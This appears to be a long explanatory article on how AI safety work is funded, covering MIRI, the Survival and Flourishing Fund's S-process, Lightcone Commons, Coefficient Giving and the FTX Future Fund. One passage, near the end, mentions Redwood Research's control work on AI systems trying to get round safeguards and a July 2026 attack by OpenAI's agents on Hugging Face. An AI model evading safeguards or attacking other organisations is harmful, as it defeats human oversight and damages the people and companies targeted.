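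Safe Superintelligence got much of the same freedom from its investors, who accepted that there would be no product for years. It has published almost nothing. So a founder can avoid deadlines without a fortune, and one who avoids them may still choose secrecy. But Liang's money let him buy 10,000 chips before anybody else believed in the plan, which Sutskever could not have done on his reputation in 2021.

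DeepSeek had this freedom for about three years, from 2023 until its first outside round, and it is not clear that the new investors, who have no votes, have ended it. At Safe Superintelligence, the freedom depends on how much research $3 billion can fund. Sutskever argued in a podcast interview in late 2025 that it can fund more than it seems, because larger laboratories spend much of their computing power on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. He also said that the plan to go straight to superintelligence without releasing anything might change. If the best research turns out to need the largest training runs, he will have to ask investors for money again, and they will be able to compare his company with five or six richer laboratories.

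Liang's arrangement will face an earlier test if DeepSeek lists on the stock market, which it is preparing to do, possibly in 2027. It would then have to publish its accounts and sell shares to people who did not attend the four-hour investor meeting about restraint. According to 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang told investors that the first few dozen people at DeepSeek had never thought about a listing and would not have come if they had. Asked how he would balance research against the capital markets, he said that he wanted both, and that if technical progress stopped, selling access to the existing models would be enough to support a listed company.

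## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, has relied mostly on donations since 2000. Unlike the laboratories described so far, it has had no stake in a potentially valuable business to offer investors. Its donors include Jaan Tallinn, who also invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. His most visible giving is now through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses an unusual method to divide his money among many organisations.

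### An institute without a university

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no degree, founded MIRI at 20 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Brian Atkins had made money from an internet company and supplied much of the early funding. The founders at first meant to build a smarter-than-human AI themselves. Within a few years Yudkowsky decided that such a machine would be dangerous unless someone first worked out how to give it suitable goals, and the institute turned to that problem.

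Few academics took the problem seriously at the time, and a public research agency would probably have rejected an applicant without a degree. A private donor only had to find the argument convincing. Peter Thiel did, and in 2006 he offered $100,000 to match others' gifts. In 2007 he provided half of a $400,000 matching fund. The donations paid for abstract work on decision theory and mathematical logic that had no customers and that few journals would publish.

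The same arrangement made MIRI's budget hard to predict. A matching gift pays out in full only if the charity raises enough from other donors, and the largest sums came from very few people, who might not give again. In May 2021 MIRI announced two gifts of cryptocurrency worth about $20 million in total. An anonymous donor gave $15.6 million, with limits on how much MIRI could spend each year, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the rest.

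MIRI still raises part of its money through matched donations, as it did in 2006. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,607,000 for MIRI. Of that, $215,000 was a fast grant awarded earlier in the year. The other $1,392,000, or 87%, was a pledge to match outside gifts, so it depended on MIRI finding other donors.

### Tallinn's giving

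Tallinn made his fortune as a founding engineer of Skype, the internet telephone service. He has said that Yudkowsky's essays first persuaded him, in 2009, that advanced AI could be dangerous. Yudkowsky's institute needed wealthy donors at the time, and Tallinn has since funded a large part of the field that grew up around it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019. The table's figures up to 2024 are sums of the round totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and the figures for the last two years come from its later announcements.

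| Year | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | 2 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | 2 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | 2 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | 2 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | 2 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | 1 | $34.9 million |
| 2026 | 1 (main round only) | $63.6 million |

The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised for Tallinn. Each round's total at least matched the fund's estimate, and most exceeded it, but this is of limited use to applicants planning the next year's payroll.

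In 2025 the fund recommended 88 grants, averaging about $390,000. The largest went to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop ($2.0 million), the AI Policy Institute ($1.6 million) and MIRI. Smaller grants went to a laboratory at Cornell University, a charity that campaigns against ageing and several researchers working alone or in tiny groups. Some of these do the kind of theory MIRI started with, such as the Agent Foundations Field Network, which got $244,000 for two projects.

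Nearly all the grants were for general support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) asks for no reports and generally doesn't track what recipients do afterwards, although the charity that pays the money may ask for some. Few foundations give their grantees so much freedom. The fund does, however, tell applicants Tallinn's priorities, which include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, along with constructive uses of AI such as healthcare. According to Manifund, he has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for frontier laboratories that inspect one another's security before they deploy new models.

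### How the S-process works

The fund is a website that publishes recommendations. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a public benefit corporation whose main client is Tallinn, runs the process behind it. SFC makes the grants to companies, while grants to charities often come through donor-advised funds. The process, called the S-process (short for "simulation process"), has five steps.

1. Organisations apply, and about 40 people called speculators can give them fast grants from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. A fast grant guarantees the applicant a place in the main round, and counts towards any later recommendation.
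2. A group of evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, read the applications. For each applicant they take up, they draw a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve usually falls, because the first $100,000 may pay for a researcher and the tenth for a nicer office.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.
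4. Software combines the curves and simulates who would get what. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, describes the rule as everyone taking turns to give to the best opportunity still open to them. He has been an evaluator for the fund four times.
5. The evaluators discuss the results and redraw their curves. The funder does the same, settles the total budget and can adjust the final amounts.

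In an invented example, a funder has $600,000 and two evaluators, Rosa and Tom. The funder scores each successive $100,000 given to Rosa at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and each $100,000 given to Tom at 9, 5 and 3. The six highest scores are 10, 9, 8, 6, 5 and 4, so Rosa directs $400,000 and Tom $200,000.

The three applicants are a theory group, a company that tests AI models and a policy group. Each has asked for $300,000. The evaluators score the first, second and third $100,000 for each applicant.

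| Applicant | Rosa's scores | Tom's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 10, 8, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Testing | 7, 5, 2 | 8, 4, 2 |
| Policy | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 5, 3 |

Because Rosa has twice as much to give, she takes two turns for each of Tom's.

| Turn | Evaluator | Gives $100,000 to | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rosa | Theory (10) | Testing (7) |
| 2 | Rosa | Theory (8) | Testing (7) |
| 3 | Tom | Policy (9) | Testing (8) |
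| 4 | Rosa | Testing (7) | Theory (6) |
| 5 | Rosa | Theory (6) | Testing (5) |
| 6 | Tom | Policy (5) | Testing (4) |

The theory group gets $300,000, the testing company $100,000 and the policy group $200,000. Tom would have chosen the testing company on turn 6 if Rosa hadn't already funded its first $100,000, which he scores at 8. He scores the second $100,000 at 4. The order of turns affects the result when the steps are this large, but would matter much less if the software moved a few dollars at a time.

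If the funder trusts Tom more and swaps the budgets, so that Tom takes two turns for each of Rosa's, each applicant gets $200,000. The theory group loses a third of its money, although nobody has changed their mind about it.

A committee that averaged Rosa's and Tom's scores would have given the testing company $200,000 and the policy group only $100,000, even if Rosa's scores counted double. Tom's enthusiasm for the policy group would count for less because Rosa sees no value in it. The S-process is meant to avoid this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explained in its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2022) that it favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everybody quite likes.

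The fund also uses averaging for a small part of the money. Its software creates an artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of all the evaluators' curves. In 2025 this artificial evaluator accounted for $3.6 million of the $34.3 million recommended.

### The 2026 main round

Until recently, most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money came from Tallinn. Dustin Moskovitz also funded the 2026 main round. Manifund calls it the fund's first round with more than one funder, but the fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021) names two, Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb.

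The fund recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than twice the top of its estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Tallinn was to pay $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Tallinn's share nearly equals his entire 2025 round ($34.33 million), so Moskovitz accounts for nearly all the growth. These figures are from Manifund's bulletin. According to the bulletin, the fund had already cut them by about $1.4 million since announcing the results on 30 September and might revise them again.

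The evaluators sat in three groups, or tracks: a Main Track, and two others named Freedom and Fairness.

| Source of the recommendation | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Track | $31.22 million | 49% |
| Main Track | $13.49 million | 21% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $10.40 million | 16% |
| Fairness Track | $8.02 million | 13% |

The fund had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but in 2025 the track's three evaluators directed $14.0 million, about half the money. The tracks sort evaluators more than projects. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million from all sources, while the same three evaluators directed $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000. The totals therefore mostly show whose judgement the funders trusted, and Tallinn and Moskovitz apparently trusted the Freedom Track's evaluators much more than the fund had expected.

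The evaluators are a small group, and some run organisations that apply for funding. Two of the six Main Track evaluators in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were MIRI's chief executive and president. Their track supplied only $46,000 of MIRI's money, so they do not seem to have used their position to help it.

### Too many applications

One of the evaluators in the 2026 round wrote the most detailed complaint about it, *SFF is very suboptimal*. The evaluator had been told to expect 30 hours of work, but the compulsory tasks alone took much longer. One task was to score their interest in 150 to 200 applications in an hour. The evaluator thinks they did not read any application in full because the applications were so long. The software also had many bugs, and applicants waited five months between the deadline and a decision.

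The criticism also covers the method, since an evaluator who misunderstands the curves will misdirect money without noticing. One experienced evaluator's curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed them after an objection. An evaluator who thought the example might be about them replied that the figure made more sense in context but otherwise agreed with the post. The curves for matching pledges were harder still, and several evaluators may have left them at the default settings.

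Another problem is that the software did not prompt evaluators to consider what other donors would have done. Suppose an organisation needs $1 million and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, is ready to pay all of it. A $1 million grant from Tallinn then saves Good Ventures $1 million and leaves the organisation no better off. According to the critic, Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to leave such organisations to it and fund good projects that it won't support.

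The fund's staff disputed some of the details, replying that evaluators only had to skim the roughly 200 applications and form opinions on 50. They had recovered a few lost notes from the software's edit log. They also pointed out that speculators had approved more than $8 million in fast grants in April and May, so urgent projects did not have to wait for September.

Mowshowitz agreed with the specific criticisms but still viewed the fund positively overall. He had sometimes spent several times the 30 hours, and wrote that nobody could keep more than 200 applications in their head. The critic also considered the fund clearly better than nothing, and guessed that its grants did more than half as much good as a better system could do with the same budget. Both had helped choose the grants, so their opinions of the results are not independent, though neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate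 the faults.

### Who could say no

The other dispute was about which grants SFC would carry out. According to the critic, the fund had been trying out confusing rules meant to keep it from funding a large share of "advocacy" projects. SFC says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

SFC set up a panel of nine outside organisations in 2026 to help it judge the disputed cases, and asked them for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC had told evaluators and speculators early on that the panel could approve or veto grants. SFC later called this a miscommunication, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for it. The panel only advises SFC, which decides whether to go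 ahead with each grant.

The correction may not have reassured applicants much. The S-process lets one enthusiastic evaluator get a project funded even if the others are indifferent, but SFC can still decline to handle the grant afterwards. Ashkie admitted in September that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions", and that SFC had not carried out some grants its evaluators wanted.

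Panel members were also judging organisations that might compete with them for the same money. SFC chose members from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, and four have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Three of these were on the 2025 list of recipients, with $289,000, $919,000 and $777,000. SFC asked the panel members because they know the field better than most outsiders. It tells evaluators how many opinions were for and against a grant but keeps each member's answer private, so an applicant cannot find out whether a rival opposed it.

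The recommendation that the fund withdrew in October over the recipient's public statements was for John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher. A year earlier, the fund had recommended $258,000 for him. Manifund did not specify the statements in its account. A private funder has every right to withdraw an offer, but the funders made the final decision after Wentworth had been through the whole evaluation, and for reasons unrelated to the evaluators' curves. MIRI's early patrons could have withdrawn their support just as quickly.

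### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure and helped develop the fund's software, opened a rival system in July 2026. It keeps the central idea of the S-process but lets any number of donors take part. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) invited anybody who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join. Donors can see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money, and can leave at any time until the round closes. They can also bring their own evaluators, or skip evaluators and choose projects themselves.

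Each donor and evaluator submits the order in which they would spend their money. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one donor with $10 million would give a project up to $100,000 and another with $5 million would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the first donor pays $66,667 and the second pays $33,333. The second donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, for a total of $83,333. If the first donor drops out, the software can recalculate everybody's share at once.

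This keeps donors from both funding the same project or each waiting for the other to pay. Applicants can reach several donors with one form, which has four required sections. Evaluators don't have to look at every application, and Mowshowitz, an evaluator on both systems, plans to ignore everything outside the areas he knows.

Habryka also promised that no donor or evaluator could block another's grant. He kept a right, much like SFC's, to refuse to handle a payment through Lightcone's own charity or company. Such a refusal is less serious than one by SFC for a donor willing to do the paperwork, who can then pay the recipient directly.

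Evaluators receive a commission of 2% of the money given on their recommendation, and the platform takes another 3%, with discounts for large donors. An evaluator whose choices attract $3 million earns up to $60,000. The commission pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for recommending what donors already like. Donors can read the evaluations and watch recorded debates, which should make pandering easier to spot if they spend the ten hours or so that Habryka suggests.

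Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. By 1 November the site's forecast was about $45 million, according to Manifund. He had planned to announce the recommendations around 23 October, but the site had still not published a list of recipients. At least one applicant had heard its result by then, since the prediction site Manifold Markets said it had been granted $275,000.

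New ways to reach donors are appearing faster than new donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for $15 million of the roughly $24 million that donors had tentatively offered when Lightcone Commons opened, and they were also the two funders of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. A third named contributor, the Long-Term Future Fund, had received $675,000 from Tallinn in 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues 2021, *July 2021*). Lightcone Infrastructure was itself one of the largest recipients in Tallinn's 2025 round, with $1.3 million. The first group of evaluators for Lightcone Commons, who advise donors on whom to fund, includes Yudkowsky and Soares. Both are leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has itself depended on a few rich donors since 2000.

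## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as the largest funder

Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mostly through Coefficient Giving, which expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. That was about sixteen times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 round. Moskovitz put $29 million into that round, a small part of his giving to AI safety.

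### A foundation with no staff

Moskovitz left Facebook, where he had made his fortune, to start the software company Asana. In 2009 he met Tuna, then a Wall Street Journal reporter. She quit her job in 2010 to plan the couple's giving full-time, and they created the foundation Good Ventures in May 2011, according to *Good Ventures*, a Stanford business school case study (Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray, 2015). By late 2015 Forbes put their fortune at more than $9 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune* (2015).

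Moskovitz and Tuna write in *Our Story* that most people advised them to focus on their passions. This didn't help them much, because they had no preferred field and wanted to do as much good as they could. An early conversation with Holden Karnofsky was more useful. Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, told them that adding iodine to salt is an easy way to prevent a leading cause of intellectual disability. They wanted to know how many other opportunities like that existed.

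Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and GiveWell set up a joint project to study causes and recommend grants, and named it Open Philanthropy in 2014. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), but the organisations stayed close. Tuna chairs Coefficient and sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient's board. Good Ventures still has no staff of its own.

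The AI grants began in 2015, more on the staff's initiative than the donors'. Tuna's main interest was global health. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she says she was glad that somebody was working on AI safety, but "I didn't fully feel the urgency the way they did". In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, now Coefficient's chief executive, says the original reasoning was that a disaster or transformation caused by AI seemed unlikely but would matter so much that it deserved attention anyway.

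For most of its history Open Philanthropy worked as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, in the words of Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly because it wanted to attract other donors, but outsiders assumed it had only one. The old name had also stopped fitting because "open" referred partly to unusual transparency. In 2014 the staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts, but they gave this up as the organisation grew. When the name changed, they also replaced the single public database of grants with a separate list for each field.

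Donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna now give through Coefficient, but few seem to give for AI, and its AI grants still depend overwhelmingly on the couple. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years, mostly to global health.

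### How a grant gets made

Coefficient chooses fields before it looks for organisations. It considers how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, and how much progress more money could buy (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In a field such as lead poisoning, staff can measure blood lead levels and estimate the good done per dollar. They cannot observe a small fall in the probability of a catastrophe, so in fields that aim to reduce such risks they set intermediate goals and rank proposals by judgement.

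Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by one of Coefficient's senior AI grantmakers, describes where the proposals come from. Some people answer a public call, and the grantmaker often reshapes their plan. Past grantees ask for renewals, and staff encourage the best of them to grow. Grantmakers also decide that some organisation ought to exist, search for a founder and help that person start it. This last approach takes far more staff time per dollar, but the team has moved towards it because applications left too many gaps. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support. To free up staff for the new approach, the team closed one of its public calls, which left people with their own ideas one fewer way to apply.

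The primary investigator then studies the proposal, and a typical grant needs active approval from one other person. Good Ventures usually funds the grant, and can refuse to. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that the team has shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delay. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, the team approved an initial $10 million for an institute he is setting up to bring mathematicians into AI safety.

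These changes leave much to individual judgement. Manifund counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI teams, so $1 billion a year is about $23 million each. The twelve evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round directed about $5 million each. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year and said some recent hires had come straight from university. Another reader pointed out that those he named had all attended Harvard or Oxford.

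A reader who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund challenged Muehlhauser's claim that Coefficient had money to give but too few staff to grant it. The reader named five organisations, including the model evaluator METR and the training programme MATS, that could each use another $10 million. The fund's temporary evaluators had directed millions of dollars to such groups within a month or two. The reader argued that either this was easy enough for Coefficient to do too, or the fund was doing harm.

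Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation might still lack money because it wanted other funders, or because its extra spending would do less good than Coefficient's other grants. It might also have room to grow that Coefficient hadn't had time to check, or be waiting for a renewal. The last two reasons largely support the reader's point, since a funder willing to decide on less information could fill those gaps at once. But he also knew private facts about some groups that made him less keen on them, and outsiders can't judge how often that matters.

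### From $9 million to $1 billion

Older estimates suggest that AI safety was a small field when Open Philanthropy entered it. The Centre for Effective Altruism put total AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million. That was less than one year's payment under the $30 million grant Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI that year, so the estimate must have left out some or all of that grant. The careers advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Open Philanthropy's public database listed about $46 million of AI safety grants for 2023.

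Growth then became much faster. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, and it plans to commit about six times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024. Its grantmakers say they are giving money faster partly because they believe transformative AI may arrive within a few years. They also expect many new donors and want organisations to be big enough to use the money well.

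Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two of Coefficient's public grant lists. The AI list has 189 grants worth $324.3 million. The global catastrophic risks list has 43 grants worth $85.0 million, and some of those grants may have little to do with AI.

These lists miss a lot. The AI list for 2025 totals less than the $351 million Coefficient says it committed, although the list covers its whole AI programme. The gap is much wider for 2026. By mid-October the two lists together showed $287 million for that year, less than Coefficient committed in August. They omit its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient adds grants late and sometimes changes their dates or categories, so the second list's total for 2025 fell by $12 million in two weeks. Anyone who relies on the lists will underestimate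 Coefficient's influence, especially in the current year.

### What share of the money

Manifund's table of 1 November 2026 allows a rough estimate of how concentrated the funding is. It includes several funders not yet mentioned. Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors. Astralis, based in Britain and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses any from major AI companies. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes quick grants on behalf of several donors, and the GTR fund spends money from the German investor Jan Beckers. Macroscopic, formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research, invested in Anthropic's first round. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026.

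| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
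| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |
| **Coefficient's share** | **72%** | **54%** |

Coefficient's share falls in the table even though its giving more than doubles, because giving by all other funders rises from $157 million to $852 million. Much of that increase is a guess. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI grants by November, and said in June only that it was finalising more than $130 million. Longview's $200 million was a target on a recruitment page that it has since taken down. If the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis give only half the amounts in the table, Coefficient's share would be about 65%.

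The table also counts some money twice. Coefficient supports BlueDot, which makes its own grants, and several donors to Lightcone Commons have funds elsewhere in the list. Counting money by its source instead of by who hands it out would raise the couple's share for 2026 slightly, to about 56%, by adding Moskovitz's $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and roughly $5 million through Lightcone Commons. Some other funders are also less separate from Coefficient than they look, since it paid part of Longview's early running costs.

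Including missing funders, however, would lower Coefficient's share. The table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Adding all of that to 2025 would lower Coefficient's share to 69%. Manifund also leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which listed $7 million of grants for 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia, which promised British researchers computing power it valued at $250 million over five years. Government budgets and the laboratories' own safety teams are left out too. Manifund's larger database, Trace, has more than 800 funders, compared with 13 in the table.

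The missing money could be large. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that donors spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. Manifund's total for 2025 falls within that range, even though Coefficient's giving had doubled by then. Coefficient probably used a broader definition or counted donors that Manifund omits, and on that count 72% is too high.

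The years don't match well either. Coefficient reports the money it has promised, some of which grantees will spend over two or three years, while other rows mix payments, plans and recommendations. Coefficient is certainly by far the largest funder and probably supplies more than half of the listed money, but the second digit of either percentage is unreliable.

### Three grantees and the people they train

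Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if those systems are trying to get round the safeguards, an approach its researchers call AI control. Buck Shlegeris, Nate Thomas and Bill Zito founded it in 2021, and Open Philanthropy helped it get started. It received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and in 2026 Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over the next two years. Berger told Smith that Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Donations gave Redwood some independence, because a laboratory's customer or supplier would have found it harder to report freely on that laboratory. But the recommended grant would be worth more than $35 million a year, roughly what Tallinn gave to all 88 recipients in his 2025 round,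 and very few other donors could replace it.

Epoch AI, which Jaime Sevilla and several colleagues started in 2022, publishes data on the growth of AI and tests what models can do. Companies have little commercial reason to publish such data, so Epoch needed donors, and Open Philanthropy gave it $6.9 million in April 2023. Coefficient has now recommended $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. Average annual support will rise from less than $8.5 million to nearly $23 million, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity to match. It will need new funding to pay the added staff in 2029, when the grant will have run out.

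Coefficient's share of funding is easier to measure for BlueDot Impact, also founded in 2022, because its chief executive has said it has raised $71 million in total. Coefficient's 2025 grant of $25.6 million was 36% of that. The true share is higher, since Coefficient also gave it money in September 2026 to take over a programme of career grants. People who once applied to Coefficient for help with changing careers now apply to BlueDot, though part of the money still comes from Coefficient.

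Coefficient also supports MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Coefficient therefore helps train researchers at MATS and BlueDot, funds many of the organisations that hire them, and has supported other grantmakers they might apply to. An organisation can often survive the loss of one grant, but if Good Ventures cut its AI giving sharply, many of the field's trainers, employers and small funders would be short of money at the same time.

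### FAR.AI and its several funders

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that studies weaknesses in AI systems, has tried to avoid relying on one donor. Open Philanthropy gave it $460,000 in July 2023. Two years later it had commitments of more than $30 million, which let it plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and a safety fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. FAR.AI says this variety protects its independence and helps it survive changes in funding.

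It does not list how much each supporter promised, but judging by the other funders' budgets, Coefficient was very probably the largest and may have supplied most of the $30 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $777,000 was less than 3% of the total. Schmidt Sciences' AI safety grants that year came to about $10 million for 27 projects, an average of $370,000. The Frontier Model Forum's fund began with just over $10 million and divided most of it among many recipients in 2024 and 2025. Coefficient has also funded CSET, so the five listed supporters are not entirely separate sources.

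FAR.AI is still better protected than an organisation with only one funder. If it lost Coefficient's money, it would have to cut staff, but it could appeal to its other funders, who already know its work, instead of having to approach new donors.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several small fields, which together made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that supporting so many causes had stretched its leaders too thin and that it wanted to keep the strategies they felt more committed to. It made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and acknowledged that it was very likely leaving good opportunities behind.

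The abandoned fields included the welfare of wild animals and farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which was the field closest to AI. Most AI safety groups kept their grants, but the cut was much larger for organisations that specialised in the abandoned fields. Good Ventures had paid for much of the work done by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, over the previous 18 months, according to a reply in the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. Another foundation agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The writer also thought that Rethink Priorities had lost significant money for research on digital sentience, but admitted this was speculation.

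Berger apologised to the grantees for the unpleasant surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. He also said that his staff would need a stronger case before recommending grants likely to take up much of the donors' attention. Staff assessing an application therefore also had to consider how much trouble the project might cause Moskovitz and Tuna.

Oliver Habryka, who later opened Lightcone Commons, thought Open Philanthropy had helped to create the risk. He had worked for years on ways to bring in more donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and said that Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for this work and discouraged him from doing it. Moskovitz replied that he regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility. Habryka's account may be biased because Open Philanthropy had turned him down, but Moskovitz had little reason to accept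 blame he thought undeserved.

By October 2025 Good Ventures had partly reversed its position. It was again open to funding research on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre groups working on AI policy. A grantee could have run out of money well before this change.

### The largest funder asks for others

The same month, Open Philanthropy published its essay calling for more AI safety funders. It said that Good Ventures sometimes declined excellent opportunities, and it cited conservative policy groups as an example of a poor fit. Policy organisations also need donors whose identity suits their audience, so a European group benefits from European funders. Many grantees wanted less than half of their money to come from any single source.

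Such a ceiling makes outside donations more valuable. If an organisation limits Good Ventures to just under half of its budget, each additional $1 million from other donors lets it accept nearly $1 million more from Good Ventures. But the ceiling gets harder to keep as Coefficient's grants grow. If Redwood applied it to a grant of $35 million a year, it would have to raise more than $35 million a year elsewhere.

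The essay estimated that Open Philanthropy could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety. It supported the estimate with reasons, not a calculation, and Open Philanthropy was trying to recruit those donors, though it charged them nothing for advice. If the estimate is roughly right, Open Philanthropy was also admitting a drawback of concentrated funding. Its staff knew of work far better than some of what they were funding, but their main donor would not pay for it or was the wrong donor to do so.

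The essay also admitted that Open Philanthropy had been slow to see that better AI models made technical safety research more useful, and that in 2025 it was trying to catch up. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of that research. An independent donor with a much smaller budget could therefore fund work before the largest funder did, although it could not make up for the money that the field had missed.

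Moskovitz wrote in the 2024 discussion that more large donors had seemed to be on the way when FTX started giving money, and that he began to worry about the shortage again as soon as FTX was gone.

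## The FTX Future Fund and its collapse

For part of 2022, AI safety had a very large donor besides Moskovitz and Tuna. The FTX Future Fund opened in late February and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. It stopped operating in November, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt.

Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who also led Anthropic's second funding round that year. At 20, he had decided to make as much money as he could to give it away. He worked as a trader before founding the exchange FTX, and also owned a crypto hedge fund, Alameda Research. Three colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also contributed. In its launch announcement, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion in its first year. It aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and its interests included safe AI,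 preventing pandemics, economic growth and effective altruism itself.

Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with a handful of colleagues, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start effective altruism. By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). It had passed its minimum for the year in four months.

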